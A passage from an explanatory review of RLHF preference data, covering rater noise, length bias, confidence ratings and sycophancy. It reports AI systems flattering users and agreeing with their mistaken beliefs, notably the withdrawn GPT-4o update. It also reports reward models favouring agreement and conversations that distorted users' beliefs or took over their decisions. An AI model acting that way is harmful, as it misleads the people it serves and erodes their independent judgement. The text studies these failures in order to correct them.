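For p = 0.9, swapping 10% of the labels lowers p to 0.82, and swapping 30% lowers it to 0.66. Most labels still favor A, so accuracy on that pair needn't change. But the reward difference that best fits the labels falls from 2.2 to 1.5 with 10% swapped, and to 0.7 with 30% swapped. When the difference is smaller, a model trained on limited data is more likely to rank the pair in the wrong order.

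Here are Wu's results for the smaller reward model:

| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy, percentage points | Test pairs ordered differently from the clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

At 10%, many of the changes in order must have cancelled out, because some pairs became right and others became wrong. The test labels are also noisy, so accuracy is less sensitive to the damage.

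Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. The model trained with half the labels swapped picked responses that were no better than random ones. Its own scores for its picks still rose as it had more responses to choose from, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady improvement. With no signal left in the labels, it also ranked longer responses higher.

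The reversal formula predicts that unreliable ratings mostly reverse close pairs, and swapping the labels of close pairs did the most damage in Wu's experiments. But independent rating errors with no bias towards either response never reverse more than half of the pairs at a given difference, while Wu reversed all of the closest 30%. Reversing them all teaches the model to prefer the worse response, whereas random errors mostly teach it that the two responses are similar. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much close pairs influence the model than of how much ordinary unreliability harms it.

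### Errors that raters share

More labels help only if the errors differ from one label to the next. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stress could bias many raters in the same way. They hypothesize that people who spend long hours on distressing material come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If so, their preferences would reflect their working conditions as well as the quality of the responses.

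A simple model shows why averaging wouldn't help. Suppose a share f of the labels comes from raters under strain, and strain raises their probability of choosing the comforting response by δ. The overall probability becomes

p + f × δ.

If 20% of labels come from strained raters and δ is 0.15, a preference for the comforting response that should be 50% becomes 53%. Collecting a million labels would only give a more precise estimate of the 53%. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 53% preference gives the comforting response a reward advantage of about 0.12. That is small for one pair, but reinforcement learning can exploit it if it recurs across many prompts.

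Shared conditions also make a dataset less informative than it looks. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and give one label each, with a correlation of 0.1 between labels in the same group, their labels are only as informative as about 48 independent ones.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these numbers for illustration and have no data from raters. Most of the evidence they cite on strain comes from content moderation, and it is unclear how far it applies to people who compare AI responses. They suggest checking whether preferences drift during a work session or after a rise in distressing prompts, while accounting for changes in topic, instructions and models. An ordinary repeat test could miss the effect, because a rater under the same strain both times may give the same biased rating twice.

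### What PRISM participants said two years later

In 2025, Kirk and colleagues invited 530 PRISM participants back for *PRISM-X*. The share who used language models every day had grown from 5.3% in 2023 to 32.3%. The researchers showed participants the description they had written in 2023 of how an AI system should behave, and 92.0% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, though 46.8% edited the text, mostly in small ways. Only requests for personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8%.

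This suggests that people's general wishes are fairly stable, but agreeing with one's own earlier statement is an easy test. Wu's participants readily accepted choices they hadn't made when a page presented those choices as theirs. Asking people to write a new description before seeing the old one would be a harder test.

A person's general wishes can also stay the same while their ratings of particular responses vary. *PRISM-X* can't show how reliable the original ratings were, because participants held new conversations and didn't re-rate the responses they had rated in 2023.

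It does show how well ratings and rankings match within a single sitting, because participants both rated and ranked their four conversations. They ranked their highest-rated conversation first 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order and 0 is chance) was 0.57, which means that about four in five pairs of conversations had the same order in both. The mismatches may come from noise or from the difference between rating and ranking.

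There is also indirect evidence that the 2023 ratings captured some lasting preferences, because two years later participants preferred models trained on them. But a model adapted to each person's own ratings scored only 1.5 points out of 100 higher than one trained on everyone's. Individual ratings may have been too noisy to learn much from, or people may have wanted largely the same things.

### Checks a developer can afford

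The simplest check is to show people some items again. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between and preferably in a different session. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. The developer can then estimate the error directly:

s = √(average squared difference between first and second ratings / 2).

If four repeats differ by 5, 20, 10 and 15 points, the average squared difference is 187.5 and s is about 9.7. With 100 repeats, the estimate of s is typically within about 7% of the true value if errors are normal. The developer can put s into the reversal formula to choose a minimum rating gap. A single s for everyone hides differences between people, but judging one person's reliability takes at least 15 to 20 repeats, according to Ghafouri and colleagues. At a 5% repeat rate, that person would have to rate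 at least 300 items. PRISM's average of about 49 ratings per person would give only two or three repeats.

Even a few repeats can reveal a serious problem, such as random answering. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. They gave exactly the same rating in 16 of 24 repeats for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. With 24 repeats, the margin of error is nearly 20 percentage points, which is small enough to rule out random answering but too large to show whether people were more consistent on one question than another.

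Rewording an item tests whether its rating depends on the phrasing. When people rate responses, it is safer to reword the question than the user's message, because a new message changes the context. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest replacing "Is this response helpful?" with "Does this response assist the user effectively?". Adding "and complete" to a question about accuracy would be a bad test, because it changes what raters are judging. Showing each version to a different half of the raters requires no extra ratings, but it only shows whether the average shifts. To find out whether individuals change their answers, the developer has to show both versions to the same people, ideally days apart.

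People can also give the same answer every time while judging something other than quality, which none of these repeats would reveal.

Averaging ratings from k people divides s by √k if they share the same view of the two responses and make independent errors. With s = 15 and a real difference of 10 points, the chance of a reversal falls from 32% with one rater to 21% with three and 15% with five. If the raters disagree about which response is better, the average describes the group and may not match any one rater's view. Averaging does not remove errors the raters share, so it helps to spread the extra ratings across different work sessions and, where possible, different annotation companies.

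## What quality ratings reward

*Validity* is how far a rating measures what it is used to measure. Developers use quality ratings to measure how good responses are, so the ratings are valid only if responses score higher because they are better. A rater could give response A an 82 every time and still be scoring little more than its length.

The argument for trusting quality ratings has three premises:

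1. Raters can see how good a response is.
2. Their ratings report what they see.
3. What pleases them now is what the model should learn.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. A patient may not notice a wrong dose in a clear and friendly answer. Someone else may recognize that an answer corrected them fairly but rate it low because the correction hurt. A third person may enjoy a message the assistant drafted for them, send it, and regret it the next day.

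### Features that people reward

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used PRISM to study what people reward when they rate AI responses. They analysed 29,347 opening-turn responses rated by 1,396 participants. Before their conversations, the participants had rated how important it was that an AI system's responses had qualities such as being factual, safe, helpful and creative. The researchers devised a rough measure, computable from the text, for each of seven such qualities. For factuality they counted numbers and names, and for helpfulness they measured how similar the response was in meaning to the prompt. They also measured five features that were not in the survey, including length, lists and headings, and the language of refusals and AI disclaimers.

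They then modelled each rating as

rating = conversation effect + sum of (weight × feature) + model effect + position effect + error.

The conversation effect absorbs whatever the responses to one prompt share, such as the subject and the rater's generosity. The model effect absorbs how well people rate a given language model in general. Each weight is the change in rating, in points out of 100, when a feature rises by one standard deviation among responses to the same prompt:

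| Feature | In the survey? | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.56 |
| Closeness to the prompt (for helpfulness) | Yes | +3.69 |
| Refusal or disclaimer language | No | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | No | +1.93 |
| Absence of defects such as cut-off text (for coherence) | Yes | +1.58 |
| Cautionary phrases (for safety) | Yes | +0.05 |

In the running example, A's 3-point lead over B is about what half a standard deviation of extra length would predict.

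Model and position effects alone explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations. Adding the measures of the seven surveyed qualities raised this to 22.6%, and adding the five other features instead raised it to 23.1%. Adding both sets raised it to 25.6%, so most of what people responded to is in neither set.

When participants rated their chosen response on the seven qualities after each conversation, they also found it more factual the longer it was than its rivals (a standardised association of 0.09). The count of numbers and names made almost no difference (0.01). This fits the *lens model* in psychology, in which people use visible cues to infer a quality they can't observe directly. Length may have been a fair cue here because PRISM's responses were short by design, so an extra sentence may well hold a fact that the other responses left out. It is a worse cue when models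 can pad their answers freely.

### What a comparison within one prompt can show

Each comparison uses one person's ratings of answers to one prompt, so the length result can't come from generous people receiving longer answers, or from some subjects attracting both long answers and high ratings. It also can't come just from better models writing more, because the model effects control for differences between models. In later turns, where participants rated two samples from a single model, length still had the largest weight, though that weight fell to 1.84 points.

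The design can't show that length itself raises ratings. Longer responses may also be more complete or more accurate, and nobody checked their facts. To separate these explanations, a developer would have to lengthen some responses without adding content and have people rate both versions. The near-zero weight on cautionary phrases also doesn't show that people ignore safety, because the number of such phrases was almost unrelated to how safe participants thought a response was. The study gives good reason to doubt that raters can recognize quality on factual matters, but it doesn't measure how often they fail to.

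### What people say they want

If ratings reflect the qualities people care about, someone who puts factuality first should reward it more than others do. Whether PRISM participants did so depends on how one measures factuality. With measures computed from text, participants' priorities made no detectable difference to what they rewarded (an average of 0.09 points, with a standard error of 0.08). When Chen and colleagues instead used other participants' perceptions of each language model, such as how factual they had found its responses, the average effect was 0.93 points. The effect disappeared when the researchers deliberately paired a participant's priority for one quality with others' perceptions of a different quality.

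So people's stated priorities do match their ratings when models are compared on perceived qualities. A developer who compared survey answers only with counts of names and numbers would wrongly conclude that people don't know what they want. But the match doesn't show that the perceptions are accurate. If everyone takes length as a sign of factuality, people who care about facts will favour models that others find factual, and all of them may be responding to length.

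Participants who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more. Their relative priorities over the seven qualities did not predict how much weight they gave length. The program that searched for such requests found only about a fifth of them, so the result covers people who asked explicitly.

The reasons people gave for choosing a response are less useful for finding such effects. People who said they chose a response because it was factual usually also rated it as factual (an association of 0.55), but this reason had almost no relation to the text measure (0.01) or to length (0.03). An explanation collected along with a rating therefore describes the rater's impression, and a developer can't learn from it that length produced that impression.

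Personal information barely helped to predict people's choices. A model without it put 65.8% of held-out pairs in the right order. The most useful personal information, what participants had written about their other conversations, added 0.13 percentage points. A better model of everyone's ratings, with no personal information, added 1.11 points. Stated priorities brought no detectable gain, and demographic information made predictions worse. People did differ in how much they rewarded length, but most held only about six conversations. A participant's weights estimated from half of those conversations had almost no correlation with the weights estimated from the other half (0.02 on average).

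### Agreement

A rater who mistakes length for accuracy is at least trying to judge the response. A preference for agreement is more troubling, because raters may reward a response that agrees with them for what it implies about them.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom users of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong in a personal dispute. They read a reply that either endorsed the person's behaviour or agreed with the forum's judgement. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done.

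People rated the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, which is 0.5 to 0.9 points on a seven-point scale. They also trusted the agreeable system more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Some described it as "objective" or "honest". In one experiment, whether the reply was warm or machine-like had no significant effect on the quality ratings, so the higher scores seem to come from the endorsement itself. In another, half the participants were told that a person had written the reply, and they rated the same text about 0.6 points higher.

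These experiments compare endorsement with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition, partly because participants often took neutral replies for approval. Each participant saw only one kind of reply, so the results don't show how often one person would score an agreeable answer above a critical one. That comparison determines the label when ratings are converted into preference pairs.

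Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of one language model. One was told to put accuracy above agreement, two were told to be sycophantic to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. On a test in which a simulated user keeps arguing for a wrong answer, the accurate version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the most sycophantic one 8.7%. Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, they rated the accurate version about 0.8 points lower than the ordinary one for respect, 0.6 lower for satisfaction and 0.5 lower for trust.

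The raters never saw the answers from the accuracy test, so they didn't knowingly prefer errors, and the policy questions had no correct answers for them to reward. The instructions changed the model's tone as well as its readiness to agree, and Naveed and Fain say they can't tell which change the raters disliked.

However, neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) studied 1,500 people who consulted a chatbot about decisions such as how to invest or how much to give away. On average, 62% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised in a conversation supported what the person was already inclined to do, compared with 77% for a more sycophantic version. People found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful (by 0.07 points) and less enjoyable (by 0.03).

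Together, the three papers suggest that people rate a system lower when it agrees less than they are used to, but don't rate it higher when it agrees more. A reward model could still fail to learn where the benefit stops if most of its training pairs compare open disagreement with ordinary agreement, because the more agreeable response wins in those pairs.

### How a lean towards agreement becomes a reward

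Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when biased labels produce a biased reward. Take a prompt that contains a mistaken belief, and consider only pairs in which one response agrees with the mistake and the other corrects it. Let p be the share of people who prefer the agreeing response. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the learned reward favours agreement on average when

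average of log(p / (1 − p)) > 0.

The logarithm gives extra influence to lopsided pairs. Suppose one agreeing response is compared with ten corrections. Against nine of them, 55% of people prefer the agreeing response, and each of those pairs contributes 0.20. Against the tenth, an excellent correction, only 5% prefer it, and that pair contributes −2.94. The average is −0.11, so correction earns the higher reward even though agreement won nine of the ten comparisons.

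Public reward models favor agreeing with a user's mistaken belief on some prompts and correcting it on others. For each prompt with a mistaken belief, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and compared their average rewards. The agreeing responses scored higher on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring response from a larger sample made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the rest.

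They also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the responses, because that person probably shares the mistaken belief. They haven't tested this, but prompt writers rate the responses in almost all rated dialogues, including those in PRISM and those rated with thumbs buttons in chat applications.

### Pleasing people now

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, which it then had to withdraw. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and more recent data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

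Before the release, the update did well on OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response. Two days later, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

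OpenAI's "early assessment" is that each change "may have played a part", and that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". OpenAI gives no comparison with a version trained without the clicks, so it's unclear how much of the increase in sycophancy they caused. The testing was weak because users' approval was both part of the training and the deciding evidence for the launch, so a model that had learned to win approval would pass.

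OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This is a direct objection to the premise that a model should learn whatever pleases people now.

Data from another company suggest the same. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to search more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude for signs that a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, or take over their value judgements or personal decisions. Users gave the flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was also above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs because of the conversation. It was well below average when they had acted on Claude's words in ways that didn't reflect their own values, and many of these users expressed regret.

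Ratings therefore seem to reflect a harm once the person has noticed it. The researchers found consistent patterns across subjects, so a different mix of topics probably doesn't explain the result. But the evidence is only suggestive, because the ratings cover whole conversations and don't show how the same people would have rated other responses. Sharma and colleagues also tested one of Anthropic's reward models on prompts written to invite these harmful responses. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 responses barely changed how often the problem occurred. This reward model therefore didn't simply reproduce the pattern in the ratings, but it didn't do much to prevent the problem either.

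The wording of the rating question can also change which response people prefer. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), a study of personal questions, people asked for their immediate preference favoured the original models' answers over those of versions retrained with DPO. When asked to consider self-discovery, they chose the retrained models' answers more often, though not significantly more than half the time.

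### Where ratings remain the best evidence

Ratings are still useful, and they are by far the best measure of taste. No outside standard could prove someone wrong for liking short answers, a dry tone or a poem that rhymes. Ratings also capture preferences that surveys miss. PRISM's survey had no question about response length, and without the ratings nobody would have known how much it mattered.

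Ratings are also good at catching plain failures. PRISM participants marked down responses that broke off, repeated themselves or missed the question. OpenAI still considers the thumbs signal useful, since "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that developers should rely on what people reject, because asking which response is better mixes real quality with agreement, and more data of the same kind can't separate the two.

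Negative ratings are also biased. Peng and colleagues found that users objected to correct refusals, and PRISM participants gave lower scores to refusal language in general. A thumbs-down is good evidence when the answer is broken, but on a refusal or a correction it may only mean that the person didn't like hearing it. Ratings are least reliable for answers that are fluent, plausible and wrong, and for advice about the rater's own conduct.

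### Remedies

The simplest correction for length is to subtract its predicted effect from the ratings before forming pairs. Suppose response A is rated 3 points higher than response B and is one standard deviation longer. With the PRISM weight, length predicts a lead of 5.56 points for A, so after the correction B leads by 2.56 points and the label reverses. The reversal is right if A was padded, but wrong if A was longer because it named a side effect that B left out. Pairing only responses of similar length is safer because it discards pairs without reversing any labels.

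Applying the same length correction to everyone also ignores differences in taste. In PRISM, people's weights on length averaged 0.23 (in standard deviations of a person's ratings), with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If these weights are normally distributed, about 9% of people prefer shorter responses, and the correction goes in the wrong direction for them.

Rating accuracy separately helps only if the rater can judge it. A user who mistakes length for accuracy will do the same on an accuracy scale, and people who call an agreeable system objective will probably call it accurate too. Accuracy scores should come from someone who can check the answer, such as an expert or someone with the sources open. A separate checker is also less likely to share the user's mistaken beliefs, which matters if Shapira and colleagues are right about people who rate responses to their own prompts.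 But a checker can't tell whether the tone suited the user or the answer met their need, so the user's rating is still needed.

Delayed ratings give people time to find out whether the advice worked. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". The low ratings for actions people regretted suggest that this could work where the outcome is visible, as with a repair, a recipe or a message to a friend. Delayed ratings would help less with false beliefs. Sharma and colleagues report that most users who had acted on a distorted belief still held it, and Cheng and colleagues' participants were more convinced that they were in the right after agreeable replies. Such people might give the same high rating a month later. There are also harms that users would not think to rate. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel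 more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports one such harm from a three-week study. Longer delays also mean that fewer people will answer and that it is harder to tell which response deserves the score.

Combining signals is unavoidable, and the weights matter as much as the choice of signals. Suppose a correction scores 1 point higher than an agreeable error on the main reward but 2 points lower on users' clicks. With weights of 0.8 on the main reward and 0.2 on clicks, the correction wins by 0.4. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the error wins by 0.2, although neither signal has changed. An addition that looks harmless by itself can therefore change which response wins, as OpenAI suspects happened with GPT-4o.

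Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty when a response agrees with a false belief:

corrected reward = reward − λ × agreement.

They derive the smallest penalty weight λ that keeps training from making the model more sycophantic than it was before, and prove that this choice changes the trained model as little as possible. They haven't tried it in training. The penalty applies only to prompts with a false belief, so the developer has to know which beliefs are false and needs a program that reliably detects agreement with them.

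A developer with that knowledge could use it more directly by checking responses for accuracy first and forming pairs only from those that pass. The developer would then use users' ratings to choose between a brief correct answer and a detailed one, but never between a correct answer and a pleasant mistake. This works for questions with checkable answers, but advice about a quarrel with a friend often can't be checked. In that case, before looking at what users reward, the developer has to decide how much endorsement the model should give.

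## Self-reported confidence as a preference signal

People reward length and agreement when they rate quality, so a developer might ask them something else, such as how sure they are. But "confidence" can mean four things, and a column with that name in a dataset could hold any of them:

| Quantity | Who reports it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *Label confidence* | Rater | "I'm fairly sure that response A is better than response B" |
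| *User confidence* | User | "I'm now 80% sure that I should appeal" |
| Trust in the AI | User | "The assistant is probably right" |
| Stated confidence | AI system | "I am somewhat sure that the answer is C" |

Users' trust in an assistant's arguments is easy to mistake for confidence in their own views. In *Does Your AI Agent Get You?*, Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2025) recruited 200 people to debate with an AI assistant whether a fictional venue suited a company event. Participants rated their confidence in each of the assistant's arguments from "very low" to "very high". These ratings measure trust in the arguments, so someone who answers "very low" may be completely sure of the opposite view.

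Label confidence is how sure a rater is of a preference they have already given. A developer could instead use user confidence to create the preference, by marking the response that left people surer as "chosen".

### Weighting and filtering by label confidence

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes an early OpenAI reward model whose labellers compared two summaries and rated, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one was better than the other. Some people say they are sure more readily than others, so the researchers set a separate confidence threshold for each labeller. Above that threshold, the researchers expected the labeller's choices to match their own 80% of the time.

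They used only labels above the thresholds to decide which reward model was best. They trained on the rest too, because less confident labels were less useful but still better to include than to omit. A label that is right 60% of the time carries about a tenth as much evidence as one that is right 80% of the time, but a developer who has already paid for it loses that evidence by dropping it.

Confidence can also serve as a weight or a soft label, as rating gaps do. A soft label needs *calibration*, which *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) defines as the match between confidence and accuracy. Calibrated people who report 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Preferences rarely have a right answer, so *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) instead adjusts each annotator's stated confidence according to how often other annotators agreed with them at that confidence level. In a simple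 version, if a rater says "certain" on 200 pairs and a second rater agrees on 150 of them, the soft label for the first rater's "certain" is 0.75.

Developers can ask annotators for probabilities directly. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) did this for images and found that far fewer annotators could provide the benefits of pooling many people's single choices. But *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) cited evidence that people are poorly calibrated when they give numbers, and offered its 480 annotators an "unsure" option instead. A few verbal confidence levels, each converted to a number using measured agreement, seem a reasonable compromise.

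### Certainty and strength

A rater can be certain about a difference that hardly matters, such as one misspelt word in a recipe, yet have to guess when the difference matters a great deal, such as when one of two answers about a drug gives a dangerous dose and the rater doesn't know which.

The recipe pair should get a soft label near 1 and a small margin. The drug pair needs a rater who knows the dose. Raters can't use a scale from "slightly better" to "much better" to report that they are unsure about the drug pair, and a certainty scale doesn't record how small the difference is in the recipe pair. A developer who needs both the rater's certainty and the size of the difference therefore has to ask two questions.

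Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement between annotators as a sign of preference strength, but it is arguably closer to a sign of certainty. Stated strength helped their reward model less, and they suspect this is partly because people's reports of it are inherently noisy.

Raters' behaviour can also reveal uncertainty. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reports that annotators who went back and forth between two responses at least twice disagreed with each other more often, while annotators who re-read were more likely to agree. Both habits take time, which may be one reason response time alone reveals little about a preference.

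### Whether sure raters are more often right

Raters who feel sure agree with each other more, but there is still plenty of disagreement among them. In *PADMÉ* (2026), three people judged each of 150 pairs and marked their answers as a guess, leaning or certain. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.545 on the 41 pairs where all three were certain and 0.270 on the rest.

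Knowing the subject also helps. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints* (2024), annotators said how well they knew a party's position on an issue. Their labels matched a reference set with a kappa of 0.61 when they were at least quite sure of the position, and 0.34 when they couldn't make even a reasonable guess. It may therefore be useful to ask annotators "How well do you know this subject?" as well as "How sure are you of your choice?"

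The link between confidence and accuracy can also reverse. In *Maximizing Information Gain in Privacy-Aware Active Learning of Email Anomalies* (2024), two groups of ten people labelled emails, and more confident people were more accurate in one group but less accurate in the other. With groups that small, either result could be due to chance, but psychologists have found the same reversal many times.

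*Inter-Item Differences in Metacognitive Judgments* (Koriat and Yehudai, 2026) summarises an explanation of what confidence predicts. When people choose between two options, they think of a few cues, pick the option that most of the cues favour, and feel surer the more the cues agree. People with similar backgrounds draw on similar cues, so confidence predicts whether other people will make the same choice. It predicts whether the choice is correct only where the popular choice is right.

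Suppose 70% of the cues that come to people's minds favour response A, and each rater thinks of five cues and chooses the response that most of them favour. Then 84% of raters choose A, including 70% of those whose cues split three to two and 99% of those whose cues all agree. Keeping only the labels from raters whose cues all agree, who are the surest, raises accuracy from 84% to 99% if A is better, but raises the error rate by the same amount if A is worse.

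*Subjective Confidence in the Response to Personality Questions* reports evidence of this risk. Across some 20 tasks, when researchers deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong, people were surer of their wrong answers than of their right ones. Length could be a shared cue that misleads raters of AI responses in the same way, since PRISM participants found longer responses more factual. Raters would then often choose padded wrong answers with high confidence, and weighting by confidence would give those choices more influence.

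The same pattern holds for personal preferences, which have no true answer. Koriat and Yehudai suggest judging confidence by whether people make the same choice again. That supports using confidence in a soft label, if the label stands for the share of people who would agree. But the link varies between questions. One of their analyses looked at people's feeling that they knew an answer they couldn't recall. The correlation between the strength of that feeling and other people's judgements averaged 0.22 and ranged from −0.41 to 0.90 across questions. It was strongest for questions that brought a lot of information to mind, so a developer should check the link separately for unfamiliar subjects.

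### Paying for honest confidence

Raters may claim to be sure because they think it makes them look competent. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, designed a payment scheme in which workers earn the most on average by being honest about their confidence. The developer hides some test questions with known answers among the others and sets a threshold T, the confidence above which a worker should answer rather than skip. Every worker starts with the same bonus. Each correct answer to a test question multiplies the bonus by 1/T, each skipped test question leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero.

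A worker who is right with probability p can expect an answer to multiply the bonus by

p × (1/T) + (1 − p) × 0 = p/T.

Skipping a question leaves the worker's bonus unchanged, so answering pays only if the worker's probability of being right, p, is greater than the threshold T. With T = 0.8 and three test questions, a bonus of 51 cents grows to a dollar if the worker gets all three right. A longer version of the rule handles several levels of confidence.

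Shah and Zhou tested these payments in nine experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with tasks that included image labelling and transcription. Workers paid this way made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted than workers on ordinary pay, and their more confident answers were more often right. The researchers call the experiments preliminary, since people who see a payment rule for only a few minutes may not fully understand it.

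The rule needs test questions with one correct answer, which most preference pairs don't have. A developer could use pairs in which one response contains a planted error, but good calibration on obvious errors may not carry over to questions of tone. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) instead proposes paying annotators bonuses based on their self-consistency. This encourages care, but a rater who always picks the longer response would also earn the bonus.

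Paying people to report their confidence honestly may not be necessary. *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017) cites comparisons in which plain self-reports did as well as, or better than, those given under a quadratic scoring rule, a standard way to reward honest probabilities with money. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) points out that such payments also depend on money being worth the same to the person whichever answer turns out to be true.

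### Results from AI annotators

Filtering by confidence has worked better when a model supplies both the labels and the confidence. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained small language models on a share of the human labels in HH-RLHF and had them label the remaining pairs. They measured a model's confidence in a label by the gap between its scores for the two responses. Larger models trained on only the most confident 30% of these labels did better than those trained on the human labels.

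This doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding that less certain human labels are worth keeping, because Afzali and colleagues compared the model's most certain labels with human labels at every level of certainty, not just the most certain ones. They also used a reward model to judge the results and ran each experiment only once.

AI judges can learn to report calibrated probabilities even when a pair has no correct answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, had a judge state the probability p that a response would be preferred, then rewarded it with

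1 − (p − y)²,

where y is 1 if a single annotator preferred that response and 0 otherwise. The average reward is highest when p equals the share of annotators who prefer it. For one judge, this raised agreement with the majority label from 78%, when the researchers simply asked for a probability, to 87%. The annotator in training was another AI model that took on different personas. A developer could score human raters in the same way against a second rater's label, but someone with unusual taste would then have to report low confidence in a preference they are sure of.

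An AI judge's confidence can also mislead unless someone checks it against human judgments. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), people and an AI judge decided which of two stories was more like a third. When both gave a confidence of 5, the highest score, they agreed 97% of the time. When the judge gave a 4 and the person was confident, they agreed no more often than chance.

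### The case for training on user confidence

Tom's insurer refused his claim, and he asks an AI assistant what to do. A developer could ask him before and after the dialogue how sure he is of his decision, and the change seems to measure whether the assistant helped. This assumes that better help makes people surer, that they can report the change, that the response caused it, and that being surer is good whether or not the belief is true. If all four assumptions hold, the developer can choose the response that raises confidence most. Hackenburg and colleagues trained on a similar quantity, the change in people's opinions, but their aim was persuasion.

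### Whether better help makes people surer

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to discover a rule about sequences of three numbers with the help of a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. Everyone first saw 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but it is easy to guess something narrower, such as "even numbers going up by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated their guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. The chatbot supplied the later sequences, and its instructions differed between five groups:

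| What the chatbot did | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Showed random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Showed sequences that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Validated the person enthusiastically | 11.8% | Plotted, but not stated |
| Showed sequences that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Had no instructions about which sequences to show | 5.9% | +5.4 |

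A developer who trained on confidence would favor the chatbot that showed fitting sequences over the one that showed random ones, even though people who saw random sequences found the rule three and a half times as often. The people who saw random sequences lost confidence, mostly with good reason, since seven in ten still had the wrong rule at the end. Among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with fitting sequences and fell by 15.8 points with contradictory ones.

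Batista and Griffiths show that even a perfectly rational person would be misled. Suppose 50 sequences fit the narrow guess and 5,000 fit the true rule, and a person thinks the two equally likely. If the chatbot had picked at random from the sequences that fit whichever rule was true, 8-10-12 would be 100 times more likely under the narrow guess than under the true rule, and the person would be right to become 99% sure of the guess. But a chatbot that picks sequences to fit the guess would show 8-10-12 whichever rule was true, so the sequence isn't evidence for either. The person becomes surer only because they don't know how the chatbot chose it.

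The result is limited by the task, which is abstract and low-stakes and has a rule that makes confirming examples misleading. The difference in discovery between fitting and contradictory sequences could be due to chance. In the random group, 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw fitting sequences, but the missing ratings are too few to explain a 66-point difference.

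In other tasks, people tend to be more confident when they are right. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found this for people who made predictions with AI help, though the link was stronger for one dataset than for the other. Rising confidence is therefore some evidence that a response helped, but it counts against the response when the most useful thing to tell someone is that they are wrong or should still have doubts.

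### Whether people can report the change

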